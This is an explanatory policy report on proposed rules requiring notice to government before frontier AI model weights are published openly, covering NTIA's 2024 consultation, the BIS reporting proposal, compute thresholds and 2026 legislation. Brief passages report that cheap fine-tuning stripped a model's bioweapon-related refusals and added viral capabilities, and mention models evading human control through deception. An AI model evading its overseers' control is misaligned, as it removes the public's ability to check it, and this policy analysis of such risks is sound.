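# Requiring developers to notify government before releasing frontier model weights openly

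## What is the proposal, and what did the 2024 consultation on open weights say about it?

A proposed pre-release notification rule would require companies to tell the government before releasing the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, for anyone to download. In some versions, government testers would also get time to examine the model before its release. The idea developed around two proceedings at the US Commerce Department in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran a public consultation on openly released models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency, proposed a reporting rule for developers.

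In the 2024 consultation, commenters covered much of the argument over whether government should intervene before a release, but they said little about notification itself. Those who most wanted caution asked for testing, delay, disclosure or outright limits, and a duty to give advance notice can only be inferred from their comments.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

An AI model's weights are numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, explains that training sets these numbers and that they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and modify it.

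Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers. Customers send text to the model and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects it to other software. Other developers post the weights online, which makes the model open-weight whether or not they also publish its code and training data. By mid-2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had all released open-weight models, though not always their most advanced ones. Open weights let researchers study a model's internals, small firms build on it, and hospitals use it without sending patient records to an outside company.

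Publication also ends the developer's control. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but people who have already downloaded it can still share it. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that, as NTIA noted, exists to keep any single party from controlling distribution. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if those weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with the company.

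Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training (fine-tuning) can remove this safeguard. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* cites MIT researchers who spent about $200 on computing to remove the safeguards on virology questions from Meta's Llama-2-70B. The altered model answered even when the prompts made clear that the user intended to release a bioweapon.

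Fine-tuning can also add abilities. The developers of Evo, a model for designing DNA, RNA and proteins, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, animals and plants) out of its training data as a precaution. Less than a month after release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center argued that when weights are public, others can reverse a developer's choice to leave an ability out, though it did not call this particular project dangerous.

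Closed models also carry risks, because users can trick them into giving forbidden answers and some developers let customers fine-tune them through an API. NTIA therefore framed its inquiry around marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already allow. Evidence available in early 2024 suggested that this added risk was small. The Johns Hopkins Center itself reported that, in several small studies, access to leading language models gave people no statistically significant advantage in planning biological attacks over people with a search engine.

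The case for acting before release depends mostly on future models and on timing. *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a comment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, mentions research on models that run only on special hardware or resist fine-tuning. MIRI wrote that without such safeguards, there is probably no way to regain control of published weights. A government that learns of a dangerous ability after release can warn people and strengthen defenses, but it cannot get the model back.

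### Disclosure, notification, testing and licensing

People who want government involved before a release often run together four different measures, which place quite different burdens on the developer.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Who receives the information | Can the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Publish facts about the model, such as test results | Everyone | No |
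| Notification | Tell an agency about a planned release in advance | The agency | Not under this duty alone |
| Pre-release testing | Let government or outside testers examine the model before the public can obtain it | The testers, and whoever they report to | Only if the rule adds a power to act on the results |
| Licensing | Wait for approval | The licensing agency | Yes |

How closely a notification rule resembles licensing depends on its details. If a developer sends notice on the morning of release, officials can do little more than read it. A month's notice leaves time for testing, but if the agency can extend that month indefinitely, the rule is in effect a licensing requirement. A notification duty on its own is much less restrictive than licensing because it leaves the release decision with the developer. An agency alarmed by what it learns would therefore need some other legal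 power to act.

Staged release is a separate idea that is often suggested alongside these proposals. The developer gives access to a few users first, then to more, and publishes the weights last, if at all. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared might help people write phishing emails. It released the model in steps, saw no significant misuse, and then published the full weights. Staged release gives the developer time to look for problems, but the developer doesn't have to tell the government anything unless a rule requires it.

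### Section 4.6 and the NTIA docket

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. In section 4.6, he directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to gather public views on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and report back with policy recommendations.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally learns without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), and works across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks,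 and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26 and gave the public until March 27 to respond. It asked how soon open models match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and how governments or companies might decide on the right degree of openness. It also asked whether an amount of training computation, such as the order's cutoff of 10^26 arithmetic operations, would remain a useful trigger for regulation. It did not specifically ask about notifying the government before a release, which may be part of why even worried commenters rarely framed their proposals that way. By April, NTIA (2024) had received 332 written comments.

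### What the advocates of caution asked for

The closest thing to a case for notification came from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, 23 people from several sectors who signed in a personal capacity. The group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024) called for "mandated developer disclosure" and "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and testing, matched to the risk of the release, instead of wholesale restrictions. The group also supported a strong policy bias toward openness. It wanted any system of staged or limited access to require developers to share certain information with whoever tests the models, which could include, where appropriate, training data, fine-tuning code, evaluation results and logs of user interactions.

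This is close to a notification duty, but the mandatory sharing is with testers, who may not be government officials, and the group left open how much regulators, researchers and the public should each learn. Since nobody can impose a small delay on a release they don't know about, a statute imposing "precautionary friction" would probably have to require some form of advance notice.

In the same comment, the Working Group divided a threshold into four parts: what a rule targets (such as computing resources or performance), the measure used for it, the value that triggers action, and the action itself. Much of the argument over 10^26 operations concerns the measure and the value. The group thought computation alone was a poor guide to risk, and pointed to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, which took far less computation to train than prominent language models but still carried risks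 of its own. It treated the action as a separate choice that should follow from a stated goal. One of its examples of an action was information disclosure, and a duty to notify would also belong in that part of the threshold.

MIRI wanted considerably more than a duty to notify. It argued that a developer should release weights only when it can be confident that they will not cause significant harm. To assess misuse, testers, including some from outside the company, would try to get dangerous help from the model with every feasible enhancement. The model might count as safe if they failed and had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities. MIRI added that no current method could establish the true limits of a model's abilities. Its standard would therefore be very hard to meet for a powerful model. MIRI also wanted authorities to monitor and audit developers, and government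 to prevent releases that are not in the public interest. The power to prevent releases belongs to licensing rather than notification.

MIRI made one remark that bears directly on notification. It considered computation thresholds adequate for now to decide when a model is advanced enough that sharing safety information about it is worthwhile, but expected them to become less effective. By its figures, the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25, well below a 10^26 threshold. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator with both the power and the mandate to change thresholds quickly.

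The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave two main recommendations in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the summary of its submission: better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Advance notice could help to enforce this restriction, but the Center did not list notice among its main recommendations.

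The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a narrower position, focusing on models that could substantially help someone bring back a dangerous extinct virus, spread one that now exists only in laboratories, or create a new pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. It suggested preparing export controls for those models. Export controls can also cover information shared within the United States, and the Center thought the Commerce Department could conceivably use them to stop a developer from posting weights for free download. It did not recommend doing so in 2024, but wanted the controls ready "when and if they become relevant".

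Anthony Barrett, another commenter, asked developers to begin with secured or limited access and to withhold the weights until they had enough confidence in their risk management. NTIA quoted the passage in a footnote to *Policy Approaches*, the chapter of its report that compares the government's options. Barrett addressed the order of a developer's release steps, and the quoted passage does not mention notifying the government.

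OpenAI's comment came closest to describing advance notice, though not notice to government. If rigorous work showed that a model posed severe risks to public safety or national security, OpenAI wrote, its developer might have a role in raising awareness before wide release, for instance by "notifying infrastructure providers". It compared this to security researchers' practice of withholding news of a software flaw until the people responsible have had time to fix it. This notice would be voluntary, would depend on severe risk being established first, and would go to those who have to defend against the model. Their need for lead time is a good reason for wanting notice. OpenAI also thought developers should assess catastrophic risk before any release, open or closed, of a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build. It wanted smaller models exempted because testing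 could take up much of their budgets.

These texts therefore don't justify citing any of these groups as a supporter of mandatory notice to government. Most of the groups asked for something close to it, and MIRI and the Center for AI Policy asked for something stronger. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which briefly summarizes 31 other comments, doesn't mention such a requirement either, though summaries that short could easily omit one. The Future Society, a nonprofit, came closest by proposing government risk categories, thresholds and safety measures tied to evaluation results. Most of the rest favored openness. The data company Databricks wanted open weights allowed even at the frontier, and the research group EleutherAI called restrictions costly and of little benefit.

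### NTIA's answer

NTIA (2024) weighed three options in its report. On July 30, 2024, it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor risks and not immediately restrict open weights.

The government could restrict the availability of weights. NTIA counted many measures as restrictions, including bans on publication, export controls, mandatory staged release and government approval before release. Such rules might keep dangerous models from hostile states and criminals. They would also slow research and could push talent abroad, and they would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters raised First Amendment objections.

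At the other end, the government could accept openness or promote it, for example with subsidies or procurement rules. This would burden developers least, but it would leave officials less able to see risks developing or prepare for them.

NTIA chose the middle option of continuously evaluating the field and building the means to respond. Monitoring would cost the government money and impose obligations on companies, which would burden small companies most. NTIA also warned that compelled disclosures to the government could be intrusive and expose proprietary information. That objection applies to a notification duty, and it becomes stronger as the notice is required to contain more information.

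In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that officials collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits. That action could include licensing or limits on publication, though NTIA said these should require significant evidence of risk. It also acknowledged that the government as yet lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

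NTIA put pre-release testing in the evidence-gathering part of its plan, separate from the restrictions. It recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use foundation models should be tested before their weights become widely available, with results made public as far as possible. This is the report's most direct support for a pre-release measure, but NTIA did not say that a developer must tell anyone about a planned release, wait for the results, or hold back a model that did badly.

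The plan relied instead on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If officials see a worrying ability in a closed model, they have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of certain advanced closed models, and to require them where it had the authority.

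Even then, it was uncertain how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and whether the lag was growing or shrinking. MIRI estimated a lag of about two years by comparing OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from March 2022, with Mixtral 8x7B, an apparently comparable open model from December 2023. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Withers (2024) expected that rising costs and growing secrecy among the leading labs might lengthen the lag.

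An average lag is also a weak substitute for knowing that a particular company will publish a particular model next month, and it gives no warning if an open-weight developer reaches a new ability first. Notification would give the government advance notice in both cases, at least from developers within reach of US law.

NTIA came close to making this argument against its own plan when it observed that most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released. It said that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after a model with the same abilities, open or closed, had been released. Testing models before release is one way to avoid this problem, but someone has to decide which models to test. NTIA listed ten factors for making that decision, including training computation, the type of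 data, measured abilities and the number of people a model affects. It gave no cutoffs and wrote that each factor's importance would vary with the situation.

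## How would a notification duty work, step by step?

Drafters of a notification rule must decide who files, what triggers the filing, what the notice contains and how long before release it is due. They must also decide whether testers receive the model, who keeps the information, and what officials may do if they find something dangerous. The most detailed US template is the reporting duty that BIS proposed in September 2024. It covered training large models, so it would need several additions to cover publishing weights.

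### What BIS proposed

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. These organizations included universities and research groups as well as companies. The duty would not have applied to a foreign lab with no US entity, even if Americans could download its models.

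A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have required a report. So would acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines. At top speed such a cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days, so BIS would have learned who had the hardware for a reportable run as well as who was planning one.

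Reports were due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each had to list activities planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If a filing was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could keep requesting corrections until it was satisfied. The company had seven days to answer clarifying questions, though it could request more time. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

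BIS had to ask about the company's current and planned training work and the security around it. It also had to ask who owned and possessed the weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team testing, where testers attack a model to find its flaws. Finally, it had to ask about anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. BIS particularly wanted red-team results on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, helped find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

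BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, or up to a year in prison for those responsible.

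### What an open release would need

A company could have complied fully with this rule and still surprised the government by publishing its model. For example, a company that reported a training run on April 15 could have posted the weights on April 20, perhaps before BIS had sent its questions, because the proposal did not require it to wait. A company could also have reported a model one year and published it the next without any advance notice. At most, it would have had to include the change in who possessed the weights in its next quarterly report. BIS could have asked about release plans, since its list of topics was open-ended, but the company could still have changed those plans after answering.

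BIS focused on training more than publication because of the law it was using. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about whether US industry can support national defense, and BIS argued that it needed to know which companies were building capable models and how reliable and secure those models were.

To cover open releases, a law would have to make publication itself a reportable event and require notice a set time before the release date. It would also have to define publication. Posting weights for anyone to download clearly qualifies, but drafters would need to decide whether giving them to several hundred researchers under contract, or to customers who run the model on their own machines, does too.

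Modified models need a rule too. BIS counted the operations in a training run, so a firm that lightly fine-tuned someone else's model would have stayed far below the threshold however capable the result was. Exempting most modified versions makes sense, since few add any danger. But the duty should probably fall on whoever first makes a set of weights public, whether or not they trained the model. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by handing the weights to someone else to post.

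The notice would have to state the planned release date, the hosting site, the license terms and the amount of computation used in training. It should also include test results for a version of the model fine-tuned by testers to remove its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. BIS's questions about how a company protects its weights would matter only until the release date.

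### What commenters said of the BIS rule

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported collecting data on the industry but objected to two features of the plan. It considered computation a poor measure of risk and wanted BIS to use performance instead, as the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had done in draft guidelines that July. The center also argued that questions about "ownership and possession" suit open-source projects poorly, since many people may contribute informally and across borders, with no clear owner.

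This second objection applies to small collaborative projects, but much less to a run of 10^26 operations, which someone has to pay for and schedule on a very large cluster. BIS described every organization then above its thresholds as a well-resourced technology company. The ownership question would be awkward mainly after publication, when everyone who has downloaded the weights possesses them.

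The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted a stronger rule. Its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) pointed out that an important ability might emerge within days, between two quarterly reports. It therefore asked BIS to require notice of unexpected dual-use capabilities within one week of discovery. Companies would also hand over anonymized profiles of their red-team testers, showing their expertise and any conflicts of interest, and the raw data from the tests, including odd results they might otherwise discard. The raw data would help because an average score can hide the one attempt in which a model gave real help with a weapon.

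Chaudhry also proposed a confidential channel for employees to report dangers to BIS, and a registry of large collections of advanced chips that officials could use to check what companies told them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy likewise asked for a voluntary reporting channel for staff and third parties in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. None of Chaudhry's five recommendations would have required notice before a developer published weights, but the one-week rule would have helped with an open release if the developer discovered the ability early enough.

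The proposal stalled. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, removing the instruction to collect the reports. BIS had already run one mandatory survey of developers in January 2024, but the quarterly reporting that was meant to follow did not begin.

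### The encryption precedent

The United States has required people to notify the government when they published encryption source code online. The government controlled exports of this code because foreign users could use it to keep secrets, and posting it where people abroad could download it counted as an export. Under a rule of January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, let people publish the code if they sent the government its internet address, or a copy, by the time of export. Only the initial export required notice, so later users of the code did not have to notify the government.

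*Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance based on a December 2004 rule, asked for an email giving a contact, the product's name and the location of the code. The publisher sent it to BIS and to an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, whose email account was at the National Security Agency (NSA). The government did not review the code first, so the publisher could send the email and post the code the same day.

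Publishers had a strong reason to comply. The law firm Kelley Drye's note *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption* explains that published code often remained subject to export rules, including their licensing requirements, until the author sent the email.

No comparable regime has covered published AI weights. In January 2025 BIS created an export control on model weights, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as the first of its kind, but it applied only to certain advanced closed-weight models. Thompson Hine's *Commerce rescinds Biden administration's AI diffusion rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced that May that it would withdraw the control. A notification duty for open weights would therefore need its own penalties.

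BIS later stopped requiring most of the encryption notices. The amendments in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) took effect on March 29, 2021, and kept the email requirement only for "non-standard cryptography", roughly proprietary or unpublished methods. BIS expected 80% fewer notices about publicly available encryption software, and said the wider changes would reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting security goals. The current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, keeps this narrower duty. Someone who has reported a web address must notify BIS again if the code moves to a new address, but not each time they update it at the same one.

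The precedent shows that a notice can be a very small burden for a publisher and that an agency can narrow the duty once it knows which notices it needs. It offers less support for a waiting period, because the encryption rule had none. Officials would also learn less from an emailed link to an AI model than from one to encryption source code. A specialist can read source code and see which encryption method it uses, but nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at the billions of numbers that make up its weights. Officials would need the developer's test results or time to run the model themselves.

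### Computation as a trigger

Computation makes a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. For each token in training, every parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the parameters are adjusted. The total is about six operations per parameter per token if a multiplication and the addition that follows it count separately, as BIS specified in its proposal.

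Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This model's training compute is well below BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations, so its developer would have had nothing to report. It is nearly four times the EU AI Act's figure of 10^25. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

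The result also depends on the model's design. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion per token would need about 3.7 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15.6 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds even though it is more than twice as large.

By the end of 2026 there was direct evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses important models. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, quoted a further remark that many had used "considerably less" and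 reported a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter stressed the word "most" in reply, since Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded the threshold.

A duty limited to open releases wouldn't have applied to Claude models, which are closed. But if Anthropic can build a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, an open-weight developer may be able to do so too. When BIS proposed that threshold in 2024, it exceeded the training computation of all or virtually all models in use, and BIS expected to revise it as technology changed. A rule written at the end of 2026 would need a lower threshold to cover the strongest open models, but it would then also cover weaker models, including older ones whose weights are already public.

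Specialized models need different thresholds. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, one-thousandth of the general threshold. BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that labs use it to set common limits on their own progress. Unlike computation, loss would capture improvements in training methods. But a trigger based on loss alone could miss dangerous abilities that a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve science problems and write code.

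### Capability as a trigger

A capability threshold is based directly on the dangerous things a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which companies name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological or chemical weapons. To measure this, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

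At least one large developer supports the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI called for national rules based on capability, with independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

A duty triggered only by worrying capabilities, though, would give developers a reason to test less, since they learn what a model can do only by testing it. Two companies could also run different tests on similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to file. With a computation threshold, both can calculate whether they have to file, and an auditor can check the calculation.

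In its 2024 comment, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group distinguished between evaluations that a threshold triggers and evaluations whose results determine whether to trigger something else. A drafter can use both. A developer whose model passed a computation threshold would have to run specified tests and give basic notice of a release. A bad result would lengthen the notice period or require the developer to give outside testers access. This combination won't catch a small but dangerous model, so the drafter would also need a separate provision for areas such as biology, or a duty like Chaudhry's to report unexpected capabilities whenever a developer finds them.

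### Where notice turns into licensing

A notification rule that allows time for testing also temporarily restrains publication, because the developer cannot lawfully publish until the notice period ends. It is still purely a notification rule as long as that period ends on a known date and no one has to approve the release.

Procedural details can give an agency a veto over release. BIS's rule let it demand corrections every 14 days until a filing was complete, which did little harm because developers did not have to wait for BIS before acting. If a waiting period before release began only when the agency accepted the notice as complete, the same provision would let officials postpone publication indefinitely. To prevent this, the drafter could start the waiting period on the day of filing, keep it running while the developer answers questions, and allow one extension of fixed length. Penalties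 for false or missing information would still give the developer a reason to file properly.

NTIA recommends that the government set criteria for testing some models before their weights become widely available, but doesn't specify what testers would receive. Through an API, they could only prompt the finished model. For an open release they also need to fine-tune it, and the simplest way to allow that is to give them the weights. Developers of closed models have good reason to resist sharing their weights, but a company about to publish has less to lose from a leak, unless testing leads it to cancel the release. To cover that case, testers need secure computers and should be required to delete their copy.

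The drafter would also have to decide how long the information stays confidential. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive". Under the Defense Production Act, officials could not have disclosed it unless the President found that withholding it was contrary to the national defense. A release date or a list of planned features loses most of its commercial value once the model is public, so an agency could publish the basic notice afterward. Raw red-team data may contain working instructions for an attack, so it would have to stay secret for longer.

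Finally, the rule must state what happens if testers find a serious danger. Under a notification duty, officials can tell the developer, ask for a delay and warn those at risk, but they need a separate legal power to stop the release. A Senate draft of September 2026 would provide that power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. If every release were lawful unless the government intervened, this would be looser than ordinary licensing, though the practical result would be the same for a developer whose model was blocked.

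### A sample timeline

The timeline below uses an invented company and an invented rule. The company is about to publish the 405-billion-parameter model from the worked example. The rule applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It combines BIS's quarterly reports with 30 days' notice before publication, and it gives the agency no power to block publication.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
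| January 15, 2027 | In its quarterly report, the company lists the training run and estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations. |
| February 12 | Training ends. The company begins the required tests, including tests on a copy with its safeguards removed. |
| March 1 | The company files notice that it will publish on March 31. It attaches its results and gives government testers the weights. The 30-day clock starts. |
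| March 5 | The agency asks about a missing cybersecurity test. The company has seven days to reply, and the clock keeps running. |
| March 19 | Testers tell the company that the fine-tuned model is unusually good at finding flaws in a widely used type of server software. |
| March 22 | The agency warns the software's makers and asks the company to wait two more weeks. The company may refuse. |
| March 31 | The notice period ends and the company may publish. Under a licensing rule, it would still need the agency's approval. |
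| April 15 | The company records the publication in its next quarterly report, and the agency makes the basic notice public. |

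## What do governments require now, and what could US law allow?

As of early December 2026, US federal law did not require developers to tell the government before publishing a model's weights. Federal officials run a voluntary testing scheme for advanced models, which reportedly excludes open-weight models. The European Union requires notice based on how a developer trained a model, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. California requires a public report by the day of release.

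### The 2026 executive order and the August framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models. The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based only on their cybersecurity capabilities. Being unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen would not qualify a model.

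A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. This sequence suits a staged release, but a company that posts weights for anyone to download has no trusted-partner stage unless it adds one.

Nothing in the order limits it to closed models. Under Section 3(c), Section 3 does not authorize mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for publishing or releasing models. Section 3(c) doesn't mention a duty to notify, but a voluntary framework can't create one. An agency that wanted to require notice would need authority from elsewhere.

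Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on August 4 and said they would not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that the framework exempts open-weight models from US companies. Nolan's account suggests that it also excludes Chinese open-weight models, though a voluntary US framework would have little influence over their developers.

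The White House had not explained the exemption when Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offered two likely reasons. The first is that a safety review would be fairly ineffective, because anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. The second is that the administration wants US companies to build more open models to compete with Chinese ones. Some evidence supports the second reason, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build US open source.

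The first reason is weaker because officials designed the benchmark to measure what a model can do, and a model's capabilities matter more when users can remove its safeguards. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) makes a better case for the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. But those differences are also a reason to design a separate test for open releases.

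The exemption may not last. At the August meeting, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have changed it since. Some open-weight developers don't welcome being left out. Nolan found that companies were unsure whether they could submit open models at all, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

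### The bills in Congress

The main U.S. House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-sponsor. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no exemption for open weights. Developers would have to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The report would give the model's release date, its intended use and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, as publishing weights does. Releasing the weights of a model already offered through an API can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report.

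This is public disclosure rather than notification, since the developer could lawfully post the report and the weights together, and the government may learn of the release at the same moment as everyone else. The timing matters because the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a deployment that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. An order would therefore be of little use against an open release unless it came before the weights were posted.

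The largest companies would probably give the government more warning. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed outside reviewers. The reviewers would report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A smaller company publishing an equally capable model would not have to hire reviewers. Congress could fill this gap by requiring companies to file the release report a fixed number of days earlier and send a copy to the Commerce Department.

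The bill's threshold creates another gap because officials could raise it from 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the company's 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold. If an open-weight developer also built a leading model below it, only Congress could extend the law to cover that model.

Anthropic privately circulated a competing draft, which Politico then published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.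 Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

On an ordinary reading, "release" includes publishing weights, though it is unclear whether the draft has a separate rule for them. The government would be warned only if an evaluator found danger, so a plan to publish weights would not by itself trigger a warning. Anthropic presented the draft as putting its June policy framework into law. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover companies that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. It would not cover small open-weight developers.

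*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bill in September (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

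### Europe, the US states and China

The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding duty to notify. Article 52 requires a developer to tell the European Commission about any general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk once training passes 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure based on their capabilities and reach. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The duty covers open-weight models. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk.

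The 405-billion-parameter model from the worked example, which takes 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would cross the EU threshold about a quarter of the way through. Its developer would know this from the training plan, so it would probably have to notify the Commission before the run was far along. That is earlier than most proposals for pre-release notice would require, but the Act does not require a second notice when the developer decides to publish the weights.

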